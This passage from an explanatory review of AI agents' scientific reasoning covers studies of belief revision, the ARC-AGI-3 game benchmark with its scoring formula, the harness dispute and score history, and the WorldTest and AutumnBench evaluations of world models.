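These figures are less damning than they first appear. A run falls in the top row if the agent leaves even one result unused, so an agent that collects more evidence has more chances to ignore some. That may be why Claude Sonnet 4.5, which tended to make the most tool calls, did worst on ignored evidence and best on revision. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise, so the 26 per cent does not mean that agents wrongly failed to revise the other 74 per cent of the time. The figure for unresolved contradictions is closer to a failure rate, and it is much lower.

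The labelling probably also exaggerated how much evidence the agents ignored. The instructions told the labelling model to leave out any link it was unsure of. It processed only 20 messages at a time, so it could easily have missed an agent using a result much later in a run. Experts who reviewed 25 runs agreed with 95.7 per cent of the labels, but they were checking labels and links the model had already made, which is a poor way to find missing links. The paper also gives inconsistent rates of revision driven by refutation. The text of an appendix puts them at 4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1 per cent for GPT-4o, far below the rates in its own table.

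Written reasoning also may not show what produced an answer. An agent can use a result without mentioning it, or discuss one that made no difference. *Can LLM Agents Efficiently Identify Appliance Faults?* (2026) gives the same caveat about its agents' explanations of their own decisions. Still, written reasoning has some value. In the study by Akke and colleagues, the beliefs read from it had a correlation of 0.76 with those implied by the experiments the agents chose.

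### Supplying the start of a better run

Ríos-García and colleagues think better harnesses won't fix these habits. In their statistical model, the choice of harness accounted for 1.5 per cent of the explained variation in success, while reasoning ability, which they estimated from separate questions, accounted for 41.4 per cent.

They also tried helping the agents by inserting part of an earlier run, either successful or failed, into an agent's history as if the agent had done the work itself. The inserted part was either the first one or two steps or everything except the last one or two. In the machine-learning tasks, the first one or two steps of a successful run were enough to improve results. In tasks that involved identifying ions or working out molecular structures, early steps helped little, and agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run.

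The failed runs are better evidence about revision than the labels, because they depend on what agents achieved and not on how another model interpreted their words. When agents in those two domains inherited nearly all of a failed run, they succeeded at most 12 per cent of the time, compared with at least 40 per cent in the machine-learning tasks. The researchers conclude that mistaken reasoning strongly anchors an agent. But the low success rates may partly reflect lost opportunities, because the software repeated every inherited action. In the ion task, each test uses up some of a limited sample, so an agent that recognised the mistake might have had too little left to correct it.

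### Why decisive results go unused

*Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing to a follow-up with newer models. The researchers tested seven models, some of them from 2026, on 60 simulated organisms with 20 invented genes each. In each organism, one gene or external signal was stuck in an abnormal state. The model could increase, decrease or block genes and switch on signals, and had to name the fault before trying to restore the organism to health. Because the researchers knew how each organism worked, they could calculate what every possible experiment would have shown.

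Claude Opus 4.6 restored all 20 organisms of medium difficulty to health but scored only 55 per cent on diagnosis. Adjusting a gene further down the chain can compensate for a fault without revealing it, so the model would have received full marks on a test that checked only for recovery.

Several faults could often explain an organism's first symptoms. Where experiments could distinguish the true fault from a rival, agents ran at least one such experiment in 91 per cent of sessions. Yet they named the right fault in only 30 per cent of those sessions. One agent ran three experiments on a gene called G008, and each result favoured the true fault over G008. It ran another 14 experiments and then named G008 as the fault. The 91 per cent figure slightly overstates how much evidence the agents had, since some organisms' symptoms had several rival explanations, each of which needed a separate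 experiment to eliminate.

To find out where the reasoning went wrong, Gogleva and colleagues gave models recorded evidence with different amounts of help:

- When a model saw one decisive result, two possible faults and what each fault predicted, it almost always chose correctly. If it started with the wrong hypothesis, it abandoned it at least 94 per cent of the time.
- When a model saw a whole session's results with the predictions for every experiment, it was right 88 to 100 per cent of the time.
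- When the researchers removed the predictions but still named the two faults, accuracy fell to between 51 and 74 per cent.

In terms of Bayes' rule, the models could compare P(E | H) with P(E | not H) when someone supplied the predictions, but they had trouble working out the predictions on their own. This gives a different picture from Ríos-García and colleagues' study. Agents may seem to ignore some evidence because they can't work out what it means, and telling them to be more open-minded wouldn't fix that.

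The models also revised when they shouldn't have. In 43 cases, the two faults predicted results so similar that random variation could account for the difference. Each model dropped its current hypothesis in 5 to 13 of these cases. A test with only cases where revision is correct would not have revealed this error.

### Making agents record their beliefs

If agents wrote down their confidence before and after each result, a tester wouldn't have to reconstruct it from their prose. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a harness for this, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. An agent enters each hypothesis in a permanent register, with a testable prediction and a starting probability. It can change the probability only by attaching evidence and giving a reason. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and as refuted only at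 0.2 or less. The agent chooses the probabilities itself, and the harness doesn't check them against Bayes' rule.

The researchers gave GPT-5.5 three problems about which crystal structures a particular computer model of atomic forces favours, and why. On one problem, the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing. It gave a refined version 0.58, then lowered that to 0.18. It had also suggested that differences in size and bonding could put atoms in order even when their charges were the same. It initially gave this idea a probability of 0.45, raised it to 0.83 after two tests, and included the idea in its final answer.

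Takahara and Mizoguchi compared this harness with an ordinary planning harness, running each three times on the same model. The planning agent spent 83 per cent of its steps on tests and never recorded a change in belief. The new harness logs belief changes automatically, but the planning agent would have had to record them unprompted, so the comparison shows only that it didn't keep such records, not that it failed to revise its beliefs. The protocol also depends on a capable model. In one run GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations, but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

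Evidence raised the probability of some hypotheses from below 0.5 to above it and lowered others from above 0.5 to below it, but every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up as supported. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that warranted them, or that it may not have tested the hypotheses it considered most likely severely enough.

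The first reading has some support. Hypotheses that the agent made by merging earlier ones started at an average probability of 0.81, compared with 0.35 for entirely new ones, so the confident hypotheses usually had evidence behind them already. But if the probabilities were accurate, about one in five hypotheses rated at 0.8 should have turned out to be false. None did, which could mean that the agent's probabilities were too low or that its tests were too easy. It could also be luck, since the agent proposed only 10 to 20 hypotheses on each problem. We can't tell from the register which explanation is right, because the same agent proposes the hypotheses, chooses the tests and decides whether the evidence is trustworthy. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest having an independent agent review the evidence and the changes in belief.

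## Games with hidden rules: ARC-AGI-3

In a game with hidden rules, the program determines what each action does and when the agent has won, so the agent doesn't have to judge its own evidence. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is the best-known test of this kind. It has 135 small games, and players must find out by experiment how each one works and what counts as winning.

### How the games work

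Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. The ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists the possible controls as up to five keys, an undo key and clicking on any square. Each game allows only some of these. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. At launch, an AI model's instructions began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explained only how to submit an action and what the model would see next turn.

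The designers tried not to favour people with particular schooling or a lot of gaming experience. The games rely on basic ideas, such as that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical, things fall or bounce, and some things pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or pictures of familiar objects, and green doesn't mean "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for one program that could solve both. If that program was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined, they considered the games too similar.

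Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that a player pressing keys at random may pass it. Later levels add rules or combine earlier ones. The designers tested these later levels with up to a million random actions to check that luck alone wouldn't solve them.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps the other 110 private, using half to test companies' models and half for its annual contest. It made the private games harder than the public ones, and different enough that practice on the public games would help less.

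Unlike the agents in NewtonBench and DiscoverPhysics, a player of ARC-AGI-3 has to form hypotheses about the goal as well as the rules.

### What a player meets in BP35

Liu and colleagues catalogued the rules of the public games from their source code, and they describe several rules of the game BP35. Suppose a player presses the left key and a shape moves one square left. She guesses that this shape is her character and that the key moves it. She presses the key again and nothing happens because a solid block is in the way, so she narrows her rule to "left moves me if the next square is clear".

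She then clicks on a green shape, and it disappears. It was supporting her character, which now moves upward. Gravity can point up in this game, and when it does, the character rises if the square above is clear. A player who expected things to fall has to revise that idea. She can then predict what will happen when she removes another support, and use that prediction to plan a route.

Real players also make wrong guesses. One player Liu and colleagues recorded thought an object in BP35 was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games. It didn't behave like one, so the player dropped the idea and tried another approach.

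### The scoring formula

ARC-AGI-3 measures action efficiency, which is how few actions a solver needs compared with people. The score for one level is:

S = [min(1.15, h / a)]²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the agent took. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero. The score for a game is:

E = min(Σ w over completed levels, Σ w · S) / Σ w

The weight w is the number of the level, so level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. The first term in the brackets stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. The final score is the average over all games.

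The technical paper illustrates the formula with a five-level game. Here is an invented one:

| Level and weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | h / a | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 20 | 25 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 30 | 100 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | – | 0 |

The weighted sum is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.09, or 3.78. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives 25 per cent. An agent that completed the same four levels at the human pace would have scored 67 per cent. An agent can complete many levels and still score low, because taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns only a quarter of the credit for a level. ARC Prize stops an agent that has taken five times the baseline number of actions on a level, since finishing after that would earn less than 4 per cent of the credit.

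An agent gets a little extra credit for beating the baseline. The paper's text caps a level score at 115 per cent, but the printed formula squares the ratio after capping it, which allows 132 per cent. Either way, a fast level can make up for a slow one, so an agent can score 100 per cent without matching the baseline on every level.

This scoring penalizes wasted experiments, unlike Chollet's 2019 formula for intelligence. It doesn't separate actions taken to learn the rules from actions taken to carry out a plan, so it measures experimental skill only indirectly. It also counts only the experiments an agent performs, so an agent can reason for any length of time and imagine a hundred experiments before each action without lowering its score.

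### The people behind the baseline

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, paying them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they completed. Ten people tried each game that made it into the benchmark. Successful attempts took a median of about eight minutes.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games, but as with ARC-AGI-2, this means only that at least two people completed each one. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the published game records that the average tester would have scored 48 per cent on the public games, so a score of 100 is well above ordinary human performance.

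### Under 1 per cent

The leading models did very badly at first. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5 per cent, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 0.4, GPT-5.4 with 0.2 and Grok 4.20 with 0.1. In 2025, a much simpler system had scored 12.58 per cent on three hidden games in an early version of the test. It was a small neural network that learned which actions were likely to change the picture and then tried many of them. The final test used different games, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the general-purpose models got little benefit from their wider knowledge.

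ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* looks at why the models failed. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize used AI coding agents to check 160 replays and reasoning records from the public games against written solutions, then had a person review the findings.

The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what the action was for. In a game called cd82, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. By its fourth action, Opus 4.7 had identified which key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had seen another key apply paint. It never worked out that it had to use the two together, and it scored zero.

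The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and used its actions to test ideas that made sense only in Breakout. People use analogies like this too, as the BP35 player did, but the models made the mistake of continuing to act on theirs.

Winning a level could reinforce a wrong theory. In ka59, Opus 4.7 acted on the wrong theory that a click teleported its character, but still completed the first level in 37 actions. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes. Opus 4.7 kept to a version of its old theory and never recovered. Like Wason's students, it had received a run of encouraging results that didn't show whether its theory was true.

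ARC Prize found that the two models tended to fail in different ways. Opus 4.7 settled on a theory quickly and held on to it when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more possibilities, including correct ones, but often didn't commit to any of them long enough to make a plan. They may therefore need opposite corrections, even though their scores were almost the same. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is a little weaker because its reasoning wasn't visible in the scored runs, so ARC Prize used separate runs that asked it to explain itself.

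### The argument over memory

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent in July 2026. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* notes that it was the first leading model to solve a whole game in ARC Prize's own tests. Later that month Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that it completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

OpenAI was puzzled that a model which had finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* did so poorly on simple puzzles, and blamed the harness. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

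OpenAI reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from turn to turn, and the other, called compaction, summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gives only the combined effect on the score, so each setting's contribution is unclear.

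Memory matters here because an experiment takes at least two turns. A player might click on a green support to test whether it holds up the character. If she forgets her prediction before she sees the result, she will still see the support disappear, but she won't know which idea she was testing or whether the result was a surprise. She may form the same hypothesis again and repeat the test. An agent that no longer has its earlier reasoning is in much the same position unless it wrote down what it was testing and what it expected.

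This casts some doubt on the replay analysis as a guide to the models themselves. GPT-5.5 repeatedly reconsidered what kind of game it was playing, as one would expect if it kept losing track of its earlier reasoning. Forgetting is a less convincing explanation for why Opus 4.7 stuck with a wrong theory.

ARC Prize kept its harness simple partly because it concluded that harnesses built for particular games mostly measure the ingenuity of the people who build them. In its early tests, a harness that researchers had built for a few public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game, but left it at 0 on BP35. ARC Prize also wanted to compare companies' models under identical conditions, a reason it gave in its reply to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

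The objection to specialised harnesses doesn't apply well to OpenAI's settings, which contain no advice about ARC-AGI-3 and are already in ordinary use. The people who set the human baseline also kept their memories between moves. But scientists have to choose what to write down, and ARC Prize can reasonably treat good note-taking as part of the test.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward the notes a model selects, and the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

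### GPT-6 Astra and the models after it

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results that ended the benchmark's reputation as unsolved. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the private games with the Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the Provider Adapter. Testing with the Provider Adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions only the higher score, 99.9 per cent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including one of TNW's own, compared that score with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, scores rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about eight weeks, which is still a very large gain.

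| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Best official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The best scores for the last three models come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't separate the harnesses. Their Standard scores come from Faisal's report on the foundation's December announcement. The earliest scores are not perfectly comparable with the later ones because the standard instructions changed to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions this change and reports a score of 1.5 per cent.

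GPT-6.2 Astra leads when its memory is intact, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads when each model has to rely on its own notes. Deciding what to write down seems to be a partly separate skill from working out the game.

GPT-6 Astra's results at different settings for private reasoning also complicate OpenAI's explanation. With the setting at "none", it scored 35.2 per cent in the Standard harness and 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter. If the model did no private reasoning, there was none to preserve, so most of that difference probably came from keeping a fuller record of the game. In the Standard harness, it scored lower with a little private reasoning (17.5 per cent) than with none. With none, it may have put more of its thinking into its visible replies, which the harness kept, but ARC Prize doesn't say whether it did.

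GPT-6 Astra used few actions when its memory was intact. At its highest reasoning setting in the Provider Adapter, it beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels and used 51.7 per cent fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood a game, it usually played about as efficiently as a person or better. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even when they won.

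The model's notes give some idea of how it did this. It recorded the positions of objects, the rules connecting them and its unfinished plans in a compact notation it made up as it went along. In one game it kept track of the lengths of several extending parts and listed which to extend, retract or shorten next. In another harness, which let it run code, it wrote a program to find a path through a maze, added rules for combat and moving guards as it met them, and checked its predictions against what it saw.

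Other researchers had already obtained similar behaviour by requiring it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema. It makes a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and revise it when a prediction fails. In July 2026 Schema scored 99 per cent on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. This somewhat overstates what a single attempt would achieve, because the researchers used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 per cent and kept the better result. Unlike Schema, the Provider Adapter supplies memory but doesn't require this cycle of testing and revision, so GPT-6 Astra's score is better evidence that the model can organise the cycle itself.

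### People and models thinking aloud

Scores and action counts don't show whether an action was an experiment. Pushing a block three times could be a test, part of a plan or stubbornness. Liu and colleagues therefore asked people to think aloud as they played the public games. They compared 144 of these human runs with 250 published runs by AI models, 100 of which used a direct interface and 150 a more elaborate harness.

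GPT-5.6 Sol classified the purpose of each stretch of play from the player's words and actions. Many actions aimed only at winning. Among those meant at least partly to gather information, the purposes were:

| Purpose | People | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a hypothesis | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| Exploring without a hypothesis | 40.6% | 10.7% |
| Investigating a surprise | 9.8% | 4.8% |
| A mixture of these | 0.1% | 35.5% |

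People and models tested hypotheses at almost the same rate. The apparently large difference in open-ended exploration depends on what the models' mixed actions contained. If most of those actions included some exploration without a hypothesis, the gap would shrink or disappear. People's short spoken remarks may have been easier for the classifier to split up than the models' long written reasoning.

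Liu and colleagues also counted how often players accepted a wrong belief about the rules and how often they corrected it. People accepted 15 wrong beliefs and corrected 11 (73 per cent), while the models accepted 593 and corrected 451 (76 per cent). With only 15 cases, the true rate for people could easily be anywhere from about half to nine-tenths, so the result doesn't show that models are better at revising. Models also write their beliefs out as explicit claims, often in code, while people leave much of their understanding unspoken, so the totals don't show that models make far more mistakes. People said they didn't understand a rule 79 times, compared with 29 for the models.

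The models' count comes from 119 winning runs in three harnesses. The researchers found no correction for 142 wrong beliefs in those runs. Some corrections may have gone unrecorded, but players often seem able to complete a game while still misunderstanding part of it, as Opus 4.7 did on the first level of ka59.

The selection of runs limits any comparison between people and models. The participants were paid volunteers who had first passed a practice game, and the study kept only the games they completed. This leaves out people who gave up, who might have been the worst at revising their beliefs. The researchers also chose only winning runs from one AI harness, VISTA, but included losing runs from other systems. They had told participants that a detailed commentary mattered more than speed, so the action counts aren't a fair measure of how efficiently people play. When the researchers checked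 small samples of the labels by hand, 97 of 100 were correct for when a player recognised a rule and 30 of 30 for the purpose of an action.

### What the high scores could mean

The simplest explanation for the scores is that leading models can now form and test hypotheses in unfamiliar environments. Several companies' models have passed 97 per cent on games that ARC Prize designed to differ from the public ones. They needed few actions, which makes blind trial and error unlikely. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, is pleased that the model builds symbolic world models, an approach he has promoted for nearly a decade. He says the key question is how robust the ability is.

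The games may also have been too simple and closed to test that ability fully. They are deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so players never have to decide whether a surprising observation was just noise. Every game has a designed goal, and players know they have done something right when they reach a new level. Liu and colleagues say that many of the rules are apparent from changes a player can see immediately. Players sometimes worked out a rule before it had ever come into effect. This happened with 4 per cent of the rules for people and between 6 and 13 per cent for the various AI systems, so players sometimes relied on familiar ideas instead of experimenting. One AI agent recognised that a game resembled peg solitaire, and another compared a game to Lights Out, an electronic puzzle, although the designers had tried to avoid existing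 games.

GPT-6 Astra's results elsewhere support this explanation. In Yang and colleagues' simulated rooms, it rarely both found the altered law and backed it with experiments. Those rooms had no levels to complete, so nothing showed an agent that it had missed the important question. In ARC-AGI-3, a wrong idea usually gets the player stuck eventually, which is a strong hint to revise it.

It is harder to assess whether a model was prepared for the test. The technical paper describes how a developer could beat the earlier ARC puzzles without seeing the private ones. The developer would have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers by computer, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. The same method could work for games, since a program can check whether a player has won. ARC Prize reports no sign of this in GPT-6 Astra comparable to the colour names that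 revealed Gemini 3 Deep Think's familiarity with the earlier puzzles, but this is weak evidence because the training data are secret.

Systems built specifically for ARC-AGI-3 can score well on it. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 section of the 2026 contest with 72.56 per cent, according to Faisal, using a system that ran offline. That is slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the Standard harness, though on a different set of private games. A high score therefore doesn't require a system that is good at much else, so someone who knew only the score couldn't tell a specialist from a general-purpose model.

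These explanations are compatible. The evidence fits a real ability to run the experimental cycle, which works best when the world is orderly, the player knows there is something to win and the harness preserves what the player has learned. Some of the score may come from practice with similar games. That would make it weaker evidence of how the models would cope with something unfamiliar, but their experiments would still be real, because they had to learn the rules of each private game by playing it.

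ARC Prize calls GPT-6 Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim the model is an AGI. It had said at the launch that saturating the benchmark wouldn't prove AGI had arrived. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and ARC-AGI-3 covers a narrow range of skills in one format. ARC Prize also says that games with fixed rules and goals don't represent the real world's complexity and open-endedness.

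The best scores also come with the least visible evidence of how the model got them. The Provider Adapter harness preserves GPT-6 Astra's private reasoning in a form that outsiders can't read. Liu and colleagues found that the model completed all 25 public games with it and 12 with the Standard harness. But with the Provider Adapter, the model's public records showed that it had recognised only 41.2 per cent of the rules it encountered, compared with 77.5 per cent when it had to write its own notes.

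## Checking that an answer came from the evidence

Neither GPT-6 Astra's high score on ARC-AGI-3 nor its incomplete public records can show how much of the games it understood.

A tester can get around this by changing something and watching what the solver does. If a solver has learned how a world works, it should notice when one of that world's rules changes. If it has drawn a conclusion from data, reversing the data should reverse the conclusion. The tester has to know in advance how the response ought to change, but doesn't have to interpret anything the solver wrote. Warrier and colleagues did this with small simulated worlds. Kate Zhang and Yuante Li did it with biology datasets in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*

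### Exploring first, with the test afterwards

Warrier and colleagues call their procedure WorldTest:

1. The tester tells the agent what type of task is coming. The agent might learn that it will have to spot a changed rule, but not which rule or when.
2. The agent explores the original environment. It has no goal and earns no reward. It can reset the environment to its starting state as often as it likes, and it decides when it is ready for the test.
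3. The tester creates a modified version of the environment with a definite objective.
4. The agent acts in the modified version, using what it has learned.
5. The tester scores those actions and nothing else.

In the paper's notation, a fixed function τ carries out step 3:

τ: (M, ξ) → (M′, R, H)

M is the original environment and ξ (xi) stands for the details of the test, such as when the rule changes. M′ is the modified environment, R is the scoring rule and H is the number of steps in the test.

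In ARC-AGI-3, a player learns while trying to win, so it can finish a level with a partly correct theory. In WorldTest, the agent has nothing to win while it explores. The tester can then ask about the whole environment, including parts the agent never saw. For example, the tester can ask whether a certain position can be reached at all. An agent could explore for hours without reaching that position and still not know whether reaching it was impossible.

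Because only actions count, the agent can store its knowledge in any form, such as notes or a program, and people can take the same test. But step 1 makes the task easier than real exploration, because an agent that knows it will have to detect a change can explore with that in mind, whereas a scientist often doesn't know how the knowledge will be used.

### Three tasks in one small world

AutumnBench, the benchmark built on this procedure, has 43 grid worlds with three tasks each, or 129 tasks in all. Most of the grids are 16 by 16 squares. Some worlds resemble board games or Atari games, and others imitate things like sandcastles or growing plants. In 17 of the worlds, the same action in the same situation can have different results, which never happens in ARC-AGI-3.

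Warrier and colleagues compare the three tasks to what people can do in their own kitchens. A regular cook can judge how much longer a covered pot needs, notice when someone has moved the knives, and plan the steps of several recipes.

To illustrate the language in which they program the worlds, they describe a treasure hunt on a five-by-five grid. The arrow keys move a grey probe. A blue bar along the top shows how far the probe is from the nearest treasure, with an error of up to one unit. Clicking on a hidden treasure turns it gold. The details below are invented, but each task follows the benchmark's rules:

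- **Filling in hidden parts.** The agent watches a recording of someone playing and sees which keys the player pressed. A mask covers part of the grid towards the end, and the agent has to choose which of six pictures belongs under it. If the probe disappears under the mask and the player then presses the down key twice, an agent that knows what the key does can work out where the probe is.
- **Noticing a changed rule.** The agent plays in a copy of the world where a rule changes partway through. For example, the bar might start getting longer as the probe approaches a treasure. The agent has to pick the first frame that couldn't have occurred under the old rules. A reading that is off by one doesn't qualify, because the bar was never exact. A long bar while the probe is sitting on a treasure does.
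- **Planning.** The agent sees a picture of part of the grid and has to make the real grid match it, without resets. The picture might show a gold square in one corner with the probe beside it. The agent would have to know that clicking reveals treasure, and then steer the probe into place.

Only the change-detection task alters the rules. The others either hide part of the scene or add a goal. They still make it hard to succeed by repeating a memorised routine, because the agent doesn't know the goal or the recording while exploring.

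### Scores on AutumnBench

The researchers recruited 517 people online. Each person did five tasks of one type, which gave 20 attempts at every task. Five models from 2025 tried each task once, and the researchers later added Claude Opus 4.6.

| | Hidden parts | Changed rule | Planning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (80th percentile) | – | – | – | 90.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 19.8% | 55.8% | 39.9% |
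| o3 | 27.9% | 22.2% | 32.6% | 27.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.2% | 9.5% | 34.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.6% | 20.3% | 14.0% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 11.6% | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-235B | 19.5% | 7.7% | 20.9% | 15.7% |
| Random choices | 16.7% | – | 39.9% | – |

People did better than the five original models on every type of task. Their score of 90.2 per cent uses the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts at each task, so it is not the score of an average participant. On a task marked right or wrong, people get full marks once about five of the 20 succeed. The researchers wanted to represent someone who was trying, and online participants varied a lot in effort. The models had only one attempt at each task.

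An agent that pressed keys and clicked at random reached 39.9 per cent of the planning goals within 1,000 steps, more than any of the five 2025 models did. An agent can therefore reach many of the goals without understanding the world. The models probably took far fewer steps, so their lower scores don't show that they knew less than a random agent.

The change-detection scores are also hard to interpret. An agent gets full marks for naming the right frame or the one before it, and nothing for an earlier frame. For a late answer, the score is:

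1.377 / (1 − x·e^(−x)) − 1.178

Here x is the number of the frame the agent chose divided by the number of the right frame. An agent that names frame 40 when the change came at frame 20 gets 0.71, and an extremely late answer gets about 0.2. Random play set off the change within 1,000 steps 80 per cent of the time. An agent that played at random for that long and then named the last frame would therefore score at least 16 per cent, and the best model scored 22.2 per cent. These scores are weak evidence that any of the models noticed the changes.

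A low score may not mean that an agent failed to learn the rules. Warrier and colleagues also built an agent that had the program for each world, so it knew the rules perfectly. It did significantly worse than people on all three tasks, partly because its planner searched only ten moves ahead. A WorldTest score depends on both learning the rules and using them, and the two can't easily be separated.

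The wording of the instructions matters too. On a sample of 24 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 26 per cent with the original instructions and 6 per cent with a version that an Anthropic tool had refined. With so few tasks, much of that difference could be chance. The gap between people and models stayed large with every version.

### Resets and waiting as experiments

Warrier and colleagues think the models explored badly because they didn't treat resetting and waiting as ways to learn. Claude Sonnet 4 never reset the world in 31 of the 43 environments. People reset more often than the models did on average in 33 of the 43.

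People also seemed to use resets differently from the models. The researchers compared each player's actions just before and just after a reset, and measured how much of one sequence reappeared in the other in the same order. The overlap averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. Someone who repeats their actions after a reset but changes one of them is doing a controlled experiment, because any difference in the result must come from that change or from chance.

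Part of this gap may come from the software. For people, the worlds ran at three to eight frames a second, and the program recorded a wait whenever they did nothing. The overlap measure counts waits as actions, so a person who paused before and after a reset would appear to have repeated a sequence. The models had no time limit on each step, and the program recorded a wait only when a model selected that action.

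Claude Sonnet 4's notes show how useful waiting can be. In a world with a single blue square, the model pressed right, saw the square move left, and concluded that the controls were reversed. The square then also moved left when the model pressed up or down, and at the edge of the grid it bounced back and forth whichever key the model pressed. The model kept adding exceptions to its theory, but its notes from the exploration phase never mention waiting. In the test recording, the square moved while the player did nothing, so the keys may never have controlled it.

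The researchers give this record as an example of their other main finding, that models often keep to the rules they learned even after seeing them contradicted. It isn't a very clear example, because the model started describing the movement as automatic once it had watched the recording. The evidence about exploration is better, because it comes from counts of actions across all the worlds.

But poor exploration can't fully explain the models' low scores. Warrier and colleagues measured the share of each world's rules that took effect at least once while the player was exploring. The average was 92.5 per cent for people and between 69 and 83 per cent for the models. The models had usually seen most of the rules in action but still scored far below people, so they probably had more trouble understanding or using what they had seen.

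### Newer models

Claude Opus 4.6 scored above zero in two environments where every earlier model had failed all three tasks. In 12 environments, every model scored zero. These results are old for the field, and later models have far outscored Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-3, so its AutumnBench score is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

A different test, *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), suggests that the weakness in updating has shrunk. Agents play 20 unfamiliar games over repeated episodes. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average score, 61.0, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 56.1. The older GPT-5 Mini averaged 22.3. From the logs, the researchers found that Claude Opus 5 and Qwen 3.8 Max tested their ideas about the hidden rules and revised those ideas when observations contradicted them. In one run, GPT-5 Mini kept choosing dishes by their position on a menu and ignored feedback on its earlier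 choices. However, the scores measure how well the agents played and don't show how they would respond if a rule changed.

*ExplorationBench* (2026) is closer in design to WorldTest. An agent explores a world using probes it chooses, then faces tasks it hasn't seen. Each world's rules conflict with what a model is likely to believe already, so it can't rely on its existing knowledge.

### Removing and reversing the evidence

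Existing knowledge is a bigger problem when the test uses real data. Many benchmarks for AI scientists give an agent a dataset and a question, then check its answer against the official one. The agent may get the answer right by analysing the data, by remembering the published result (a form of contamination), or by ruling out the other options. An answer has evidence grounding if it depends on the evidence supplied and would change if that evidence changed.

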